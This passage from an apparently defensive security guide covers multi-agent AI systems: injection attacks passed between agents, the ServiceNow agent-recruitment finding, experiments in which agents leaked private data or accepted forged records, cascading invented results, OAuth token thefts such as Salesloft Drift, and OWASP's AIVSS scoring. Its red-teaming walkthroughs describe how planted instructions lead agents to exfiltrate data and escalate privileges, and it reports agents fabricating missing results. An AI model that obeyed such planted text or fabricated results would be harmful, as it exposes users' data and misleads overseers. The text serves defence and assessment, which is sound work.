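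The request about order 5120 passes all these checks, because B did send it and nobody altered it. The thief doesn't need access to the connection between B and C. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that when attacks spread between agents, the compromised agent relays them through its normal interface.

B has general authority to request address changes, but when it acts for a customer, it should be able to change only that customer's orders. C's system therefore has to get the customer's identity from a source that B can't edit, such as the ticket system's own record of the sign-in.

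B writes to C in its own words, so nothing in the message shows that the address came from a ticket. C may also trust a request from B more than a customer's ticket, because where an instruction appears can affect whether an agent follows it. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's documentation as when it appeared in a code or data file.

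As with refunds, honest requests begin in tickets, so C can't refuse all requests that come from tickets. Here, the record of who placed the order distinguishes honest requests from dishonest ones.

### How agents find and call one another

In the simplest arrangement, a developer writes agent C's address into agent B's settings, where a reviewer can see the link. On a shared platform, agents may instead find each other by description, which can create links that no one chose.

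Many companies use an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and gives each part to a specialised agent. In the usual design, only the orchestrator has information about all the other agents. The specialised agents generally carry out its instructions without checking them independently, according to the same survey.

Agents from different companies can exchange tasks using a common standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each agent publishes a card that describes what it does, where to reach it and how callers should sign in. The supplier's agent could find D through its card. The protocol lets D's system authenticate the supplier's agent, but the company still has to decide what that agent may ask D to do.

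Authority increases along such a chain when each agent acts with its own permissions. The customer can change only her own orders, B can open any customer's record, and C can change the whole database.

An orchestrator can also widen authority by how it divides work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which one sub-agent could only describe a configuration, while another received every capability needed to turn poisoned advice into saved files. The limits on the first sub-agent did not restrict the second. In another case, with GPT-5.6-Sol as orchestrator, a user had the agents save a harmless rule and later extended it to skip permission checks for system directories. The user then asked for the Linux file that stores hashed passwords. The orchestrator didn't read it, but the rule stayed in memory, where it could affect a later task.

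### How ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a user with few privileges could get ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to carry out administrator tasks.

Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and agents on the same team could discover each other. Costello writes that customers often didn't realise their agents had been grouped.

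In the main demonstration, the attacker could create tickets but could not read other people's. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker wrote instructions into the description of a new ticket.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it.
3. The platform brought in a second agent, which could read and change records.
4. The agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

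In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents ran with the authority of whoever started the task. Here that was an administrator, so the attacker's text gave the attacker an administrator's rights, much as EchoLeak gave attackers their victims' access.

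ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers therefore can't rely on a patch and have to check their own settings, which may differ from the 2025 defaults.

| Recommended setting | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise tools that change records or send mail | A person confirms each action | The person may approve without noticing where the request came from |
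| Keep the autonomy override off, as it is by default | One autonomous tool can't make an agent's supervised tools autonomous too | Tools that someone has deliberately made autonomous |
| Put agents in separate teams by task | An agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records | Anything the agents within one team can do |
| Monitor agents' actions | Someone can spot tools that don't fit the original task | Harm done before anyone responds |

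Keeping agents in separate teams is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody notices the attack. AppOmni has a commercial interest in recommending monitoring because it announced a monitoring product in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow's confirmation means the finding doesn't rest on AppOmni's word alone.

### Experiments on attacks passed between agents

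Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 in *OMNI-LEAK*, so the success rates they report are out of date. Their system had an orchestrator and two agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent email. The database held a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. Access control correctly let the query agent open the private table only when a privileged user was asking.

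The attacker put instructions in a text field of the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in, the query agent read the instructions and fetched the private numbers. It then told the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

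Each model went through 3,000 runs, covering different attacks, questions and database sizes. The average number of questions per leak was:

questions per leak = total runs ÷ runs in which the data leaked.

GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once in every 4 to 9 questions and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. But when it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the agents below it, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions, because GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the malicious instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the stronger model.

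Even a low leak rate can produce frequent leaks. If 100 employees each ask one question a day and one question in 500 causes a leak, there will be a leak about every five days.

Newer models resist direct commands much better, but they can still accept false information from another agent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the widely used coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They asked questions about 180 invented facts, each recorded in a store of files, then added forged records that supported the wrong answer. Every forgery in the table below had two flaws that a careful reader could catch: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the archive line that every genuine record had.

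In Claude Code, Opus 5 either read the files itself or had the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read them. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol did the same with GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgery turned from right to wrong.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
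| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | Not tested | 180 | Not tested |

Delegation did no harm when the files were genuine or the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator. It did harm when a weaker sub-agent read forged files and often left the warning signs out of its summary. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing archive line all 180 times when it read the files itself, but Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included the warning and in 54 of the 84 where it did not. Wang and Mannby caution that this link between omitted warnings and wrong answers is only a correlation, and it did not hold for the archivist's note.

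The paper's title overstates the result. Codex accepted almost every forged correction notice even without delegation. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from the notice, the strong models in both products also accepted nearly all of the forgeries. A stronger model helps only if the document contains a flaw it can detect. The attack also failed in a code repository, where one search could show whether the notice was true. Access to the returns record should therefore help D, which pays claims that B reports, more than a better model would.

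Explicit commands to the agent failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them. The researchers made the orchestrators delegate and asked them to choose between two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a company's agents would take a harmful action.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. In a message presented as a relay game, the researchers asked one agent to return its owner's private data and forward the same instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits.

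In another test, the researchers used three accounts to pose as auditors and name one another as references. Many of the agents that tried to verify the audit checked with the fake auditors and then disclosed information. All three accounts had registered normally, so authentication would have confirmed only which account sent each message. In an earlier marketplace test, Microsoft Research had found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections, but the larger platform had a mix of models, so it is hard to tell how a network of only the newest models would behave.

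Attacks can also spread through shared files. In *CARI* (2026), a compromised coding agent planted instructions in a project file, and a new agent with no shared memory followed them and planted them again. With all three tested models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the attack continued through all five steps of the test.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested a small A2A system. An injected request for sensitive information failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that one refusal is weak evidence of safety.

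All of this evidence comes from demonstrations. None of these studies documents a company that lost money or data to an attack passed between its agents, whereas PocketOS and SaaStr suffered real damage from single agents. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research from 2022 to 2025, describe work on the risks of agents interacting as largely exploratory. Real cases may also be hard to recognise. In the Microsoft tests, no single agent could see where an attack had started, and a company whose logs don't show this either might blame the last agent in the chain.

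### Errors that spread without an attacker

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical system in which one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the plan. A small flaw makes them replan the same job repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks. Calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources. Some calls then fail, and agents invent the missing results, which other agents accept as true. All of this can happen without an attacker. Finally, an agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data.

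The same could happen in the example company. B asks C whether a customer's parcel has come back, but C's query times out. B's model generates a guess that the parcel is back, and B tells D, "The goods were returned." D pays the claim. The message really came from B, nobody altered it, and B was allowed to send it, but it is false, and D cannot tell that it began as a guess.

The first fix is to give C's reply a separate value for "no answer" so that ordinary software can stop the payment. The Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that operators interrupt long-running tasks. A limit on retries would also prevent one failed query from overloading the database.

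The Directorate also suggests having redundant agents validate each other's outputs and requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk. This can catch a mistake that only one agent makes, but agents that rely on the same false report may all agree. In one of Microsoft's tests, the researchers got an agent to post a false accusation against another agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. A second agent's approval is therefore useful only if that agent consults a different source.

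Cascading errors are also hard to investigate because each agent's log contains only part of what happened. If a request keeps the same task number from the ticket to the payment, an investigator can use that number to link the log entries.

### Comparing the controls

Five controls could apply to the thief's request about order 5120.

| Control | Question it helps settle | Effect on the request | What it leaves open |
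|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identities, with signed messages | Sender and alteration | None, since B really sent it | Anything an attacker gets B to send |
| Typed messages | None fully, but they limit what B can ask | B can send only an order number and an address | False values in the right format |
| Source labels | Low-trust content | C's system knows that the address came from a ticket | Labels that are wrong or get lost |
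| Delegation that can only narrow authority | Authority | C may change only the signed-in customer's orders | Mistakes within those orders |
| Fresh check at the database | Authority, just before the change | The database refuses, because someone else placed the order | Errors in the rules or records |

**Authenticated identities** are necessary, since without them anyone who can reach C could pose as B. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents on models from 2024. Signing messages and recording their origin together cut the success rate of attacks through inter-agent messages from 31% to 2.8%, though signatures alone may account for only part of that reduction. The same measures had no effect on attacks hidden in the output of tools, which still succeeded 43% of the time, because a signature can't remove an instruction that an agent has read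 from outside. That limit still applies, although the percentages are out of date.

**Typed messages** replace free text with fixed fields. If C accepts only an order number and a new address, an attacker can't use B to send C a request to delete a table. This control takes little work when B needs only a few operations, but it removes the flexibility that may have led the company to use an agent.

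Software has to attach **source labels** to the data, and the labels have to stay with it, as they do in SEAGENT. GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrase and Haiku 4.5's summaries show the risk of relying on a model to pass on a warning. The system also needs a rule that restricts actions based on the labels, or C will receive a correct label and change the address anyway.

**Narrowing delegation** means that each agent can pass on some or all of the authority it received, but never more. For one task, the permitted actions are

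permitted = customer's rights ∩ B's rights ∩ C's rights,

where ∩ means "the actions found in both". If customers may change addresses only on their own orders, C can do no more than that for a customer, however much its own account allows. The company has to define customers' rights first, since customers have no database account. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants each delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. None of this works while C holds an administrator password, because C can use the password and ignore the limits.

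**A fresh check at the final system** has the best support. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which one agent researched a task, a second approved it and a third carried it out. They simulated a complete takeover of the approving agent, so that it approved everything. Without further checks, every unsafe action went ahead.

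Safin and colleagues then added two checks before execution: a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and a policy listing which actions were allowed on which resources. Together they stopped every unsafe action. When the attacker also had the signing key, the policy alone still stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none. The policy worked because it checked only the proposed action and its scope, not the messages or documents that led to it.

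The test was small, with 60 tasks and one model, and the same team wrote the tasks and the policy. Even if a policy prevents harmful actions, an attacker may still be able to stop ordinary work. Planting a forged approval in a document led the approving agent to block 49% of legitimate tasks. A filter that removed such claims reduced this to 7%.

For B and C, the company should start with the database check, which would block the change to order 5120 even if B had been fooled, C had obeyed and every signature was valid. It should then replace free text between the two agents with typed requests, and run them under an account that can change only delivery addresses. A reviewer can test the result with two test customer accounts, using one to ask B to change the address on the other's order and then on its own. The database should reject only the first change, and the logs should link both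 attempts to the customer, B and C.

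## Checking third-party connectors and the tokens they store

Each risky path examined so far runs through an agent. But an agent often reaches a company's systems with a token that an outside supplier stores. A thief who copies that token can reach those systems without the agent, so prompt filters, approval steps inside the agent and signed messages between agents won't stop the thief.

### How a supplier comes to hold a token

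Suppose the example company buys a chat assistant for its website and wants it to look up shoppers in an online customer-records service. The connection usually works like this:

1. An administrator clicks "connect" in the supplier's product, which sends her to the records service.
2. The records service asks her to sign in and lists what the supplier wants to do, such as read customer records.
3. She agrees, and the records service issues an access token, which works for a short time. It usually also issues a refresh token, which the supplier can exchange for new access tokens.
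4. The supplier stores the refresh token on its own servers so that the assistant can keep working while she is away.

This is one of the OAuth grants that the inventory should already list. The token permits whatever the administrator agreed to, usually within the limits of her own rights, so her consent can give the supplier far more access than a junior employee's would. The supplier never learns her password, but changing it may not stop a thief who has the token, because the sign-in has already happened.

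The supplier collects a token from every customer and may keep them all in one place. A thief who gets into that store can enter many companies' systems without attacking any of them directly. According to OpenAI, a platform that stores credentials has to protect them, and the customer has to limit the access it grants. A customer can rarely check how well the supplier protects its tokens, so it should take particular care to limit the access they give.

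### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Companies could connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. In August 2025 attackers used Drift's tokens to copy those records, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google and its security firm Mandiant. Salesloft then hired Mandiant to investigate, and the findings are in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

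The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were stored there. Mandiant's final summary adds that the attackers used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, but it does not answer most of those questions.

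The attackers first counted the customer accounts, possible sales, users and support cases in Salesforce. They then exported large volumes of data, with one query for up to 10,000 cases, and searched their copies for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that these credentials were the main target. People sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so a thief with a token that can only read cases might still get into systems that Drift had never connected to.

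The attackers used stored tokens to call Salesforce's API from their own scripts, and Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. The harm did not result from a model's decision, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Some of the 700 or more organisations may not have had data stolen, and the count of 22 excludes any affected company that did not disclose it.

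Cutting off the attackers took several steps.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The attackers start querying customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | They read email in a very small number of Google accounts, using tokens for a separate Drift email connection |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |
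| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Salesloft at first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. A customer who relied on that statement could have left other stolen tokens working for another week. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing Drift's own keys, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to revoke each key in the service that issued it.

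Customers might have stopped the Salesforce queries, even though the attackers had valid tokens, by accepting Drift's token only from Drift's network addresses. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of addresses, while much of the attackers' traffic came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. The restriction would have blocked those Tor connections. However, an attacker inside the supplier's systems may be able to send queries from an approved address.

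### Two thefts in 2026

Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes Drift as one of several similar thefts in which the stolen access often looked like the supplier's normal traffic and set off none of the usual sign-in alerts.

Context AI offered consumers an office suite whose AI agents could act in their other applications. In March 2026 an intruder got into the company's Amazon cloud environment, and the company closed the environment and retired the product. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned only in April, with help from the web hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

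Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently permitted. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and decrypted settings that customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. These can include API keys and database passwords. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not protect them, because the stolen secrets could still give access to their production systems. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after disclosing it.

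A purchasing review would have missed this connection because Vercel never bought the product. Requiring an administrator to approve new OAuth grants could have blocked it. A company also shouldn't wait for its supplier to contain a breach like this. Context AI could shut down its own servers, but a copied token keeps working until it expires or Google, which issued it, stops accepting it.

Context AI says its enterprise product, which runs on customers' own systems, was unaffected. A company that runs a connector on its own systems keeps its tokens out of a shared store, but then has to protect them itself.

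In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, which sells market intelligence to sales teams. They used a dormant credential from an abandoned prototype, then pushed out a code update that collected customers' tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. The account comes from Huntress, a security company that was one of the victims.

Klue detected the breach a day after the attackers got in. Even so, more than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. They included LastPass, BeyondTrust and other security companies. A supplier that detects a theft quickly may still be too late to protect its customers, and their own security staff may have little chance to intervene.

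### How connectors mislead agents and change after approval

An agent chooses a tool partly by its description, which the supplier writes. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If a connector's description calls it "the most reliable way to find any customer", B might use it instead of the company's own lookup and send customer details to the supplier. The Directorate recommends writing descriptions in a standard format, without persuasive language. This makes the agent's choice more predictable but doesn't limit what the chosen tool does.

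OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action. This is most dangerous when the connector's token already permits writing. If the chat assistant's token covers only reading, the records service will reject the new action and the supplier will have to ask for consent again. But if the administrator approved a wider scope in case it was useful later, the action can work as soon as the supplier releases the update. OpenAI advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

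Fixing the version prevents unexpected updates to a connector that the company installs itself. It doesn't prevent them when the connector runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier, or an intruder like the one at Klue, can change the code without changing the address. The company can still save the list of tools it approved and have its gateway block any others, but this wouldn't stop an approved tool that starts behaving differently.

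A connector can change while keeping its name, so the name is weak evidence that it is still the one a reviewer approved. The Directorate also describes "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate name or a similar one. Goel explains that tools inherit the credentials of the environment they run in, which means a look-alike package on the company's own server can do more damage than its stated purpose suggests. Some tools also load new packages while they run, so a reviewer who has read the installed code may not have seen all of it.

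Microsoft describes successful attacks in which the attackers phoned employees, pretended to be IT support and guided them through the consent screen for a fake copy of Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool. The attackers needed no malware, because the employees granted the access themselves. If only a few administrators can approve new applications, attackers have fewer people to deceive, but those administrators still need to check who published the application.

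### When a minor component inherits an agent's access

How closely a connector needs to be reviewed depends more on the agent that uses it than on how simple the connector is. Two hypothetical cases from the Australian Signals Directorate show why.

In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker can use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and other agents accept the procurement agent's results because they have come to trust it.

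The example company would face the same problem if D used an outside currency converter. The converter needs no access to the payment service, but its output goes into D's prompt. An attacker who controlled the converter could tell D that a payment was smaller than it was, or add an instruction to approve it. The reviewer should therefore rate the converter by what D can do, which is approve payments of up to $10,000 each.

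In the other case, the support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. The company had added an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. The attacker compromises that component and gets the agent to use sensitive account functions. Because the company has not properly separated this agent from neighbouring ones, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

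Narrower permissions would reduce the harm in both cases. But if the company discovered the attack and withdrew one of the support agent's permissions, the agent might keep using its saved authorisation decision. Per-call authorisation fixes this, provided the system looks up the current permission each time. Keeping the support agent separate from billing would limit what the attacker could reach in the meantime.

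### Reviewing a connector

The review covers seven items.

| Item | What to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the connector and may cut it off | A named employee and a deputy, both of whom have agreed |
| Source | Who publishes it, where it runs and who stores the tokens | The package or address, matched against the supplier's own site |
| Scope | Everything the token permits, including actions the agent never uses | The grant in the service that issued it, and a test write that should fail |
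| Token lifetime | When the access and refresh tokens expire, and from which addresses they work | The issuing service's settings |
| Fixed version | Which code or list of tools the reviewer approved | A saved copy, compared with what is running |
| Renewed review | Which events suspend the approval | A written list, such as a new action, wider scope, different host, change of ownership or theft at the supplier |
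| Revocation | How to cut off access and how long that takes | The timed record of a rehearsal |

A token's scope deserves the most attention because it limits the harm the token can do, no matter who holds it. The chat assistant may need only order numbers and delivery dates. If its token can't open support cases, someone who steals it can't search them for passwords. The company should also search its support cases for passwords. Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for words such as "password" and for "AKIA", the letters that begin Amazon's long-term cloud keys.

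An access token that expires in an hour offers little protection if the supplier also stores a refresh token that works for a year. Connectors keep their permissions after people stop using them. Microsoft's software can list Salesforce applications that have been inactive for 90 days or more, and a reviewer could reasonably ask the owner at that point whether to remove the application.

OpenAI suggests asking suppliers for threat models and past security audits before connecting them. After Drift and Klue, a reviewer should also ask where the supplier keeps customers' tokens, which of its staff and programs can read them, and how it finds and removes old credentials. Good answers are a reason to prefer one supplier over another, but not to grant a wider scope, because the company usually can't verify them.

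### Rehearsing revocation

OpenAI recommends response drills before a company gives agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised capability. For the chat assistant, the company could set up a test connection and pretend that the supplier has just reported a theft:

1. Start a clock, and list every service in which the supplier holds a token or key.
2. Revoke each one in the service that issued it, and end any active sessions.
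3. Try the old access and refresh tokens. Both should fail.
4. Search the logs for everything the supplier's connection did, including requests from unfamiliar addresses.
5. Find any secrets in the data that the token could read, and practise replacing one.
6. Record what stopped working, and have the owner decide what the supplier must show before the company reconnects it.

The first step guards against the mistake in the early Drift advice, which focused on one service. The third step can reveal a system that still relies on an old permission decision.

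Revoking access also interrupts work. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although investigators found only limited reconnaissance there. Clari/Salesloft told customers that they could keep working with the last data copied from Salesforce, but they couldn't import new records, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Customers also had to reconcile their data before reconnecting. A company that knows in advance which work will stop can arrange a substitute, such as having staff answer order questions while the chat assistant is disconnected. The owner is then less likely to delay revoking access.

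The time a company needs to cut off a connector's supplier helps determine how much access the connector should have. If the company needs two days to cut off the chat assistant's supplier, it should assume that a thief could spend those two days copying everything the token can read, and narrow the token's scope until it could tolerate that loss.

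## Scoring and ranking the gaps

The example company has six risky paths and can't close them all at once, so it must decide which to close first. Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The rating depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage they could then do by reading data, changing it or stopping the system from working.

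CVSS has no input for an agent's abilities, such as its memory or its freedom to act without approval. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, adds these inputs in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The latest version appears to be 0.8, announced on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

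OWASP illustrates the idea with a database flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

The reviewer starts with a CVSS base score. It must use version 4.0, which rates harm to the system under attack separately from harm to other systems. OWASP wants the rating for other systems to cover everything the agent can reach through its tools, its delegated authority and its messages to other agents, so the reviewer needs the map of these connections before scoring.

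The reviewer then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, where 0.5 means that the agent has the ability in a limited form.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as database or cloud administration |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
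| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of how it decided | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | One fixed identity or service account | Can take on other roles while running |
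| Multi-agent | Works alone | Takes part in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Two formulas turn these values into a score:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the base and 10, so the score can't go above 10. The two remaining inputs each have three allowed values.

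| Input | Value | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already using the flaw |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 (default) | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists |
| Threat multiplier | 0.50 | No exploit is known |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Controls are absent or ineffective |
| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | Controls exist but are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic misuse |
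| Mitigation factor | 0.67 | Controls are effective, validated and consistently enforceable |

OWASP sets the first two multipliers almost equal because an attack on an agent is often just a piece of text, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. OWASP assumes weak mitigation by default because controls on agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. The lowest mitigation factor is 0.67 because OWASP judges that no control can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls this number provisional. It is currently based on consensus among the designers, not measurements, and OWASP plans to adjust it as companies report how well their controls work.

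The final score falls into one of four bands: Low (0.1–3.9), Medium (4.0–6.9), High (7.0–8.9) or Critical (9.0–10.0).

### An official example in full

One of OWASP's ten worked examples resembles agent C. In it, poor session handling lets an agent keep administrator credentials from an earlier session and use them for privileged actions without extra scrutiny.

For the base score, OWASP assumes that the attacker works over a network, has an ordinary user account, and needs no special skill or help from anyone else. The credentials give full control of the system, so harm to its confidentiality, integrity, and availability is rated High. No harm spreads to other systems. The resulting CVSS score is 8.7.

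| Factor | Value | OWASP's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The agent takes privileged actions by itself |
| Tools | 1.0 | It has powerful administrative tools |
| Language | 1.0 | Plain language drives its planning |
| Context | 1.0 | It chooses actions from the state of the system |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its administrative role limits how much its actions vary |
| Opacity | 1.0 | Nobody can audit why it kept and used the credentials |
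| Persistence | 1.0 | The credentials lasted across sessions |
| Identity | 1.0 | It runs under an identity inherited from the earlier session |
| Multi-agent | 0.5 | It works with one or two other systems |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It has no relevant ability to change itself |

The factor sum is 8.0. With the default multiplier and no mitigation:

uplift = (10 − 8.7) × (8.0 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 1.0088

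score = (8.7 + 1.0088) × 1.00 = 9.7088

OWASP rounds this to 9.7, which is Critical.

### How well the scores separate risks

The ten official examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity bands. Their final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0; seven are Critical and three are High. Three of the examples show how the differences shrink.

| Official example | Base | Final score |
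|---|---|---|
| An outsider's instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps administrator credentials | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| A crafted message causes errors in a chain of agents | 7.1 | 9.4 |

The first and last examples were 2.3 points apart and end up 0.5 apart. OWASP also tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, because the scale is ordinal. A higher band means a worse risk, but a one-point difference has no fixed size in money or harm. OWASP warns against averaging scores for the same reason. A company that follows this advice has no way to choose among these three examples, and if its agents are powerful, most of its list may be Critical.

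The formula makes this hard to avoid. For an agent with a factor sum of 8 and a multiplier of 0.97, the unmitigated score simplifies to

score = 7.76 + 0.224 × base.

A point of CVSS severity therefore adds less than a quarter of a point to the final score. Even a trivial flaw in such an agent scores about 7.8 (High), and any flaw with a base score of 5.4 or more is Critical. In OWASP's own ten examples, the uplift mostly narrows the differences between scores and reverses the order of only one pair, although OWASP expects it to reorder findings significantly compared with CVSS.

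Mitigation has a much larger effect. The next table uses the same agent.

| Base | No mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 5.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 7.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 9.0 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

Raising the base from 2.0 to 9.0 adds 1.6 points, while rating the controls "partial" instead of "absent" subtracts 1.4 to 1.7. One judgement about the controls can therefore outweigh nearly the whole range of technical severity. Scores are also capped at 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation, so a partly mitigated gap can never be Critical, whatever harm it allows.

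Suppose one gap has a base score of 5.0 and no controls, and another has a base score of 9.0 and partial controls. Their final scores are 8.9 and 8.1. A company that sorts by final score fixes the first gap first, even though its underlying flaw is less severe. A company that follows OWASP's advice treats the two as equal because both are rated High. If the first gap had a base score of 5.4, it would be rated Critical and come first under either method.

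"Partial" covers everything from an untested filter to a working payment limit that doesn't count the total. An agent's owner has an incentive to choose it, so the reviewer should keep the default of 1.00 until a test shows that the control works.

The factors have problems too. All ten count equally, so in OWASP's examples an assistant that has no tools and gives inaccurate answers has the same factor sum, 6.5, as a compromised code library that takes over a whole machine. The identity factor gives its lowest, and therefore best, value to a fixed service account. Agent C's shared administrator password would therefore score 0, and replacing it with access in the requester's name could raise the factor to 0.5 or 1, even though the change is an improvement. The change should reduce the base, though, because fewer people could cause serious harm through C.

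### Gaps without a software flaw

CVSS was made to score software flaws, and many of the worst gaps don't involve one. The production database works correctly when it accepts C's administrator password, so there is nothing to patch. The only problem is that C has too much access, so the gap has no natural CVSS base score.

A reviewer can still describe the path as if it were a flaw and rate it. OWASP does something similar in an example where an attacker extorts a chief executive with a deepfake. But two competent reviewers may describe the same path differently and get different base scores. They may also choose different threat multipliers, because researchers have published many attacks of this kind but nobody has published one on this company's agent C. With a base score of 5.0 and a factor sum of 8, treating the gap as having no known exploit lowers the score from 8.9 to 7.0.

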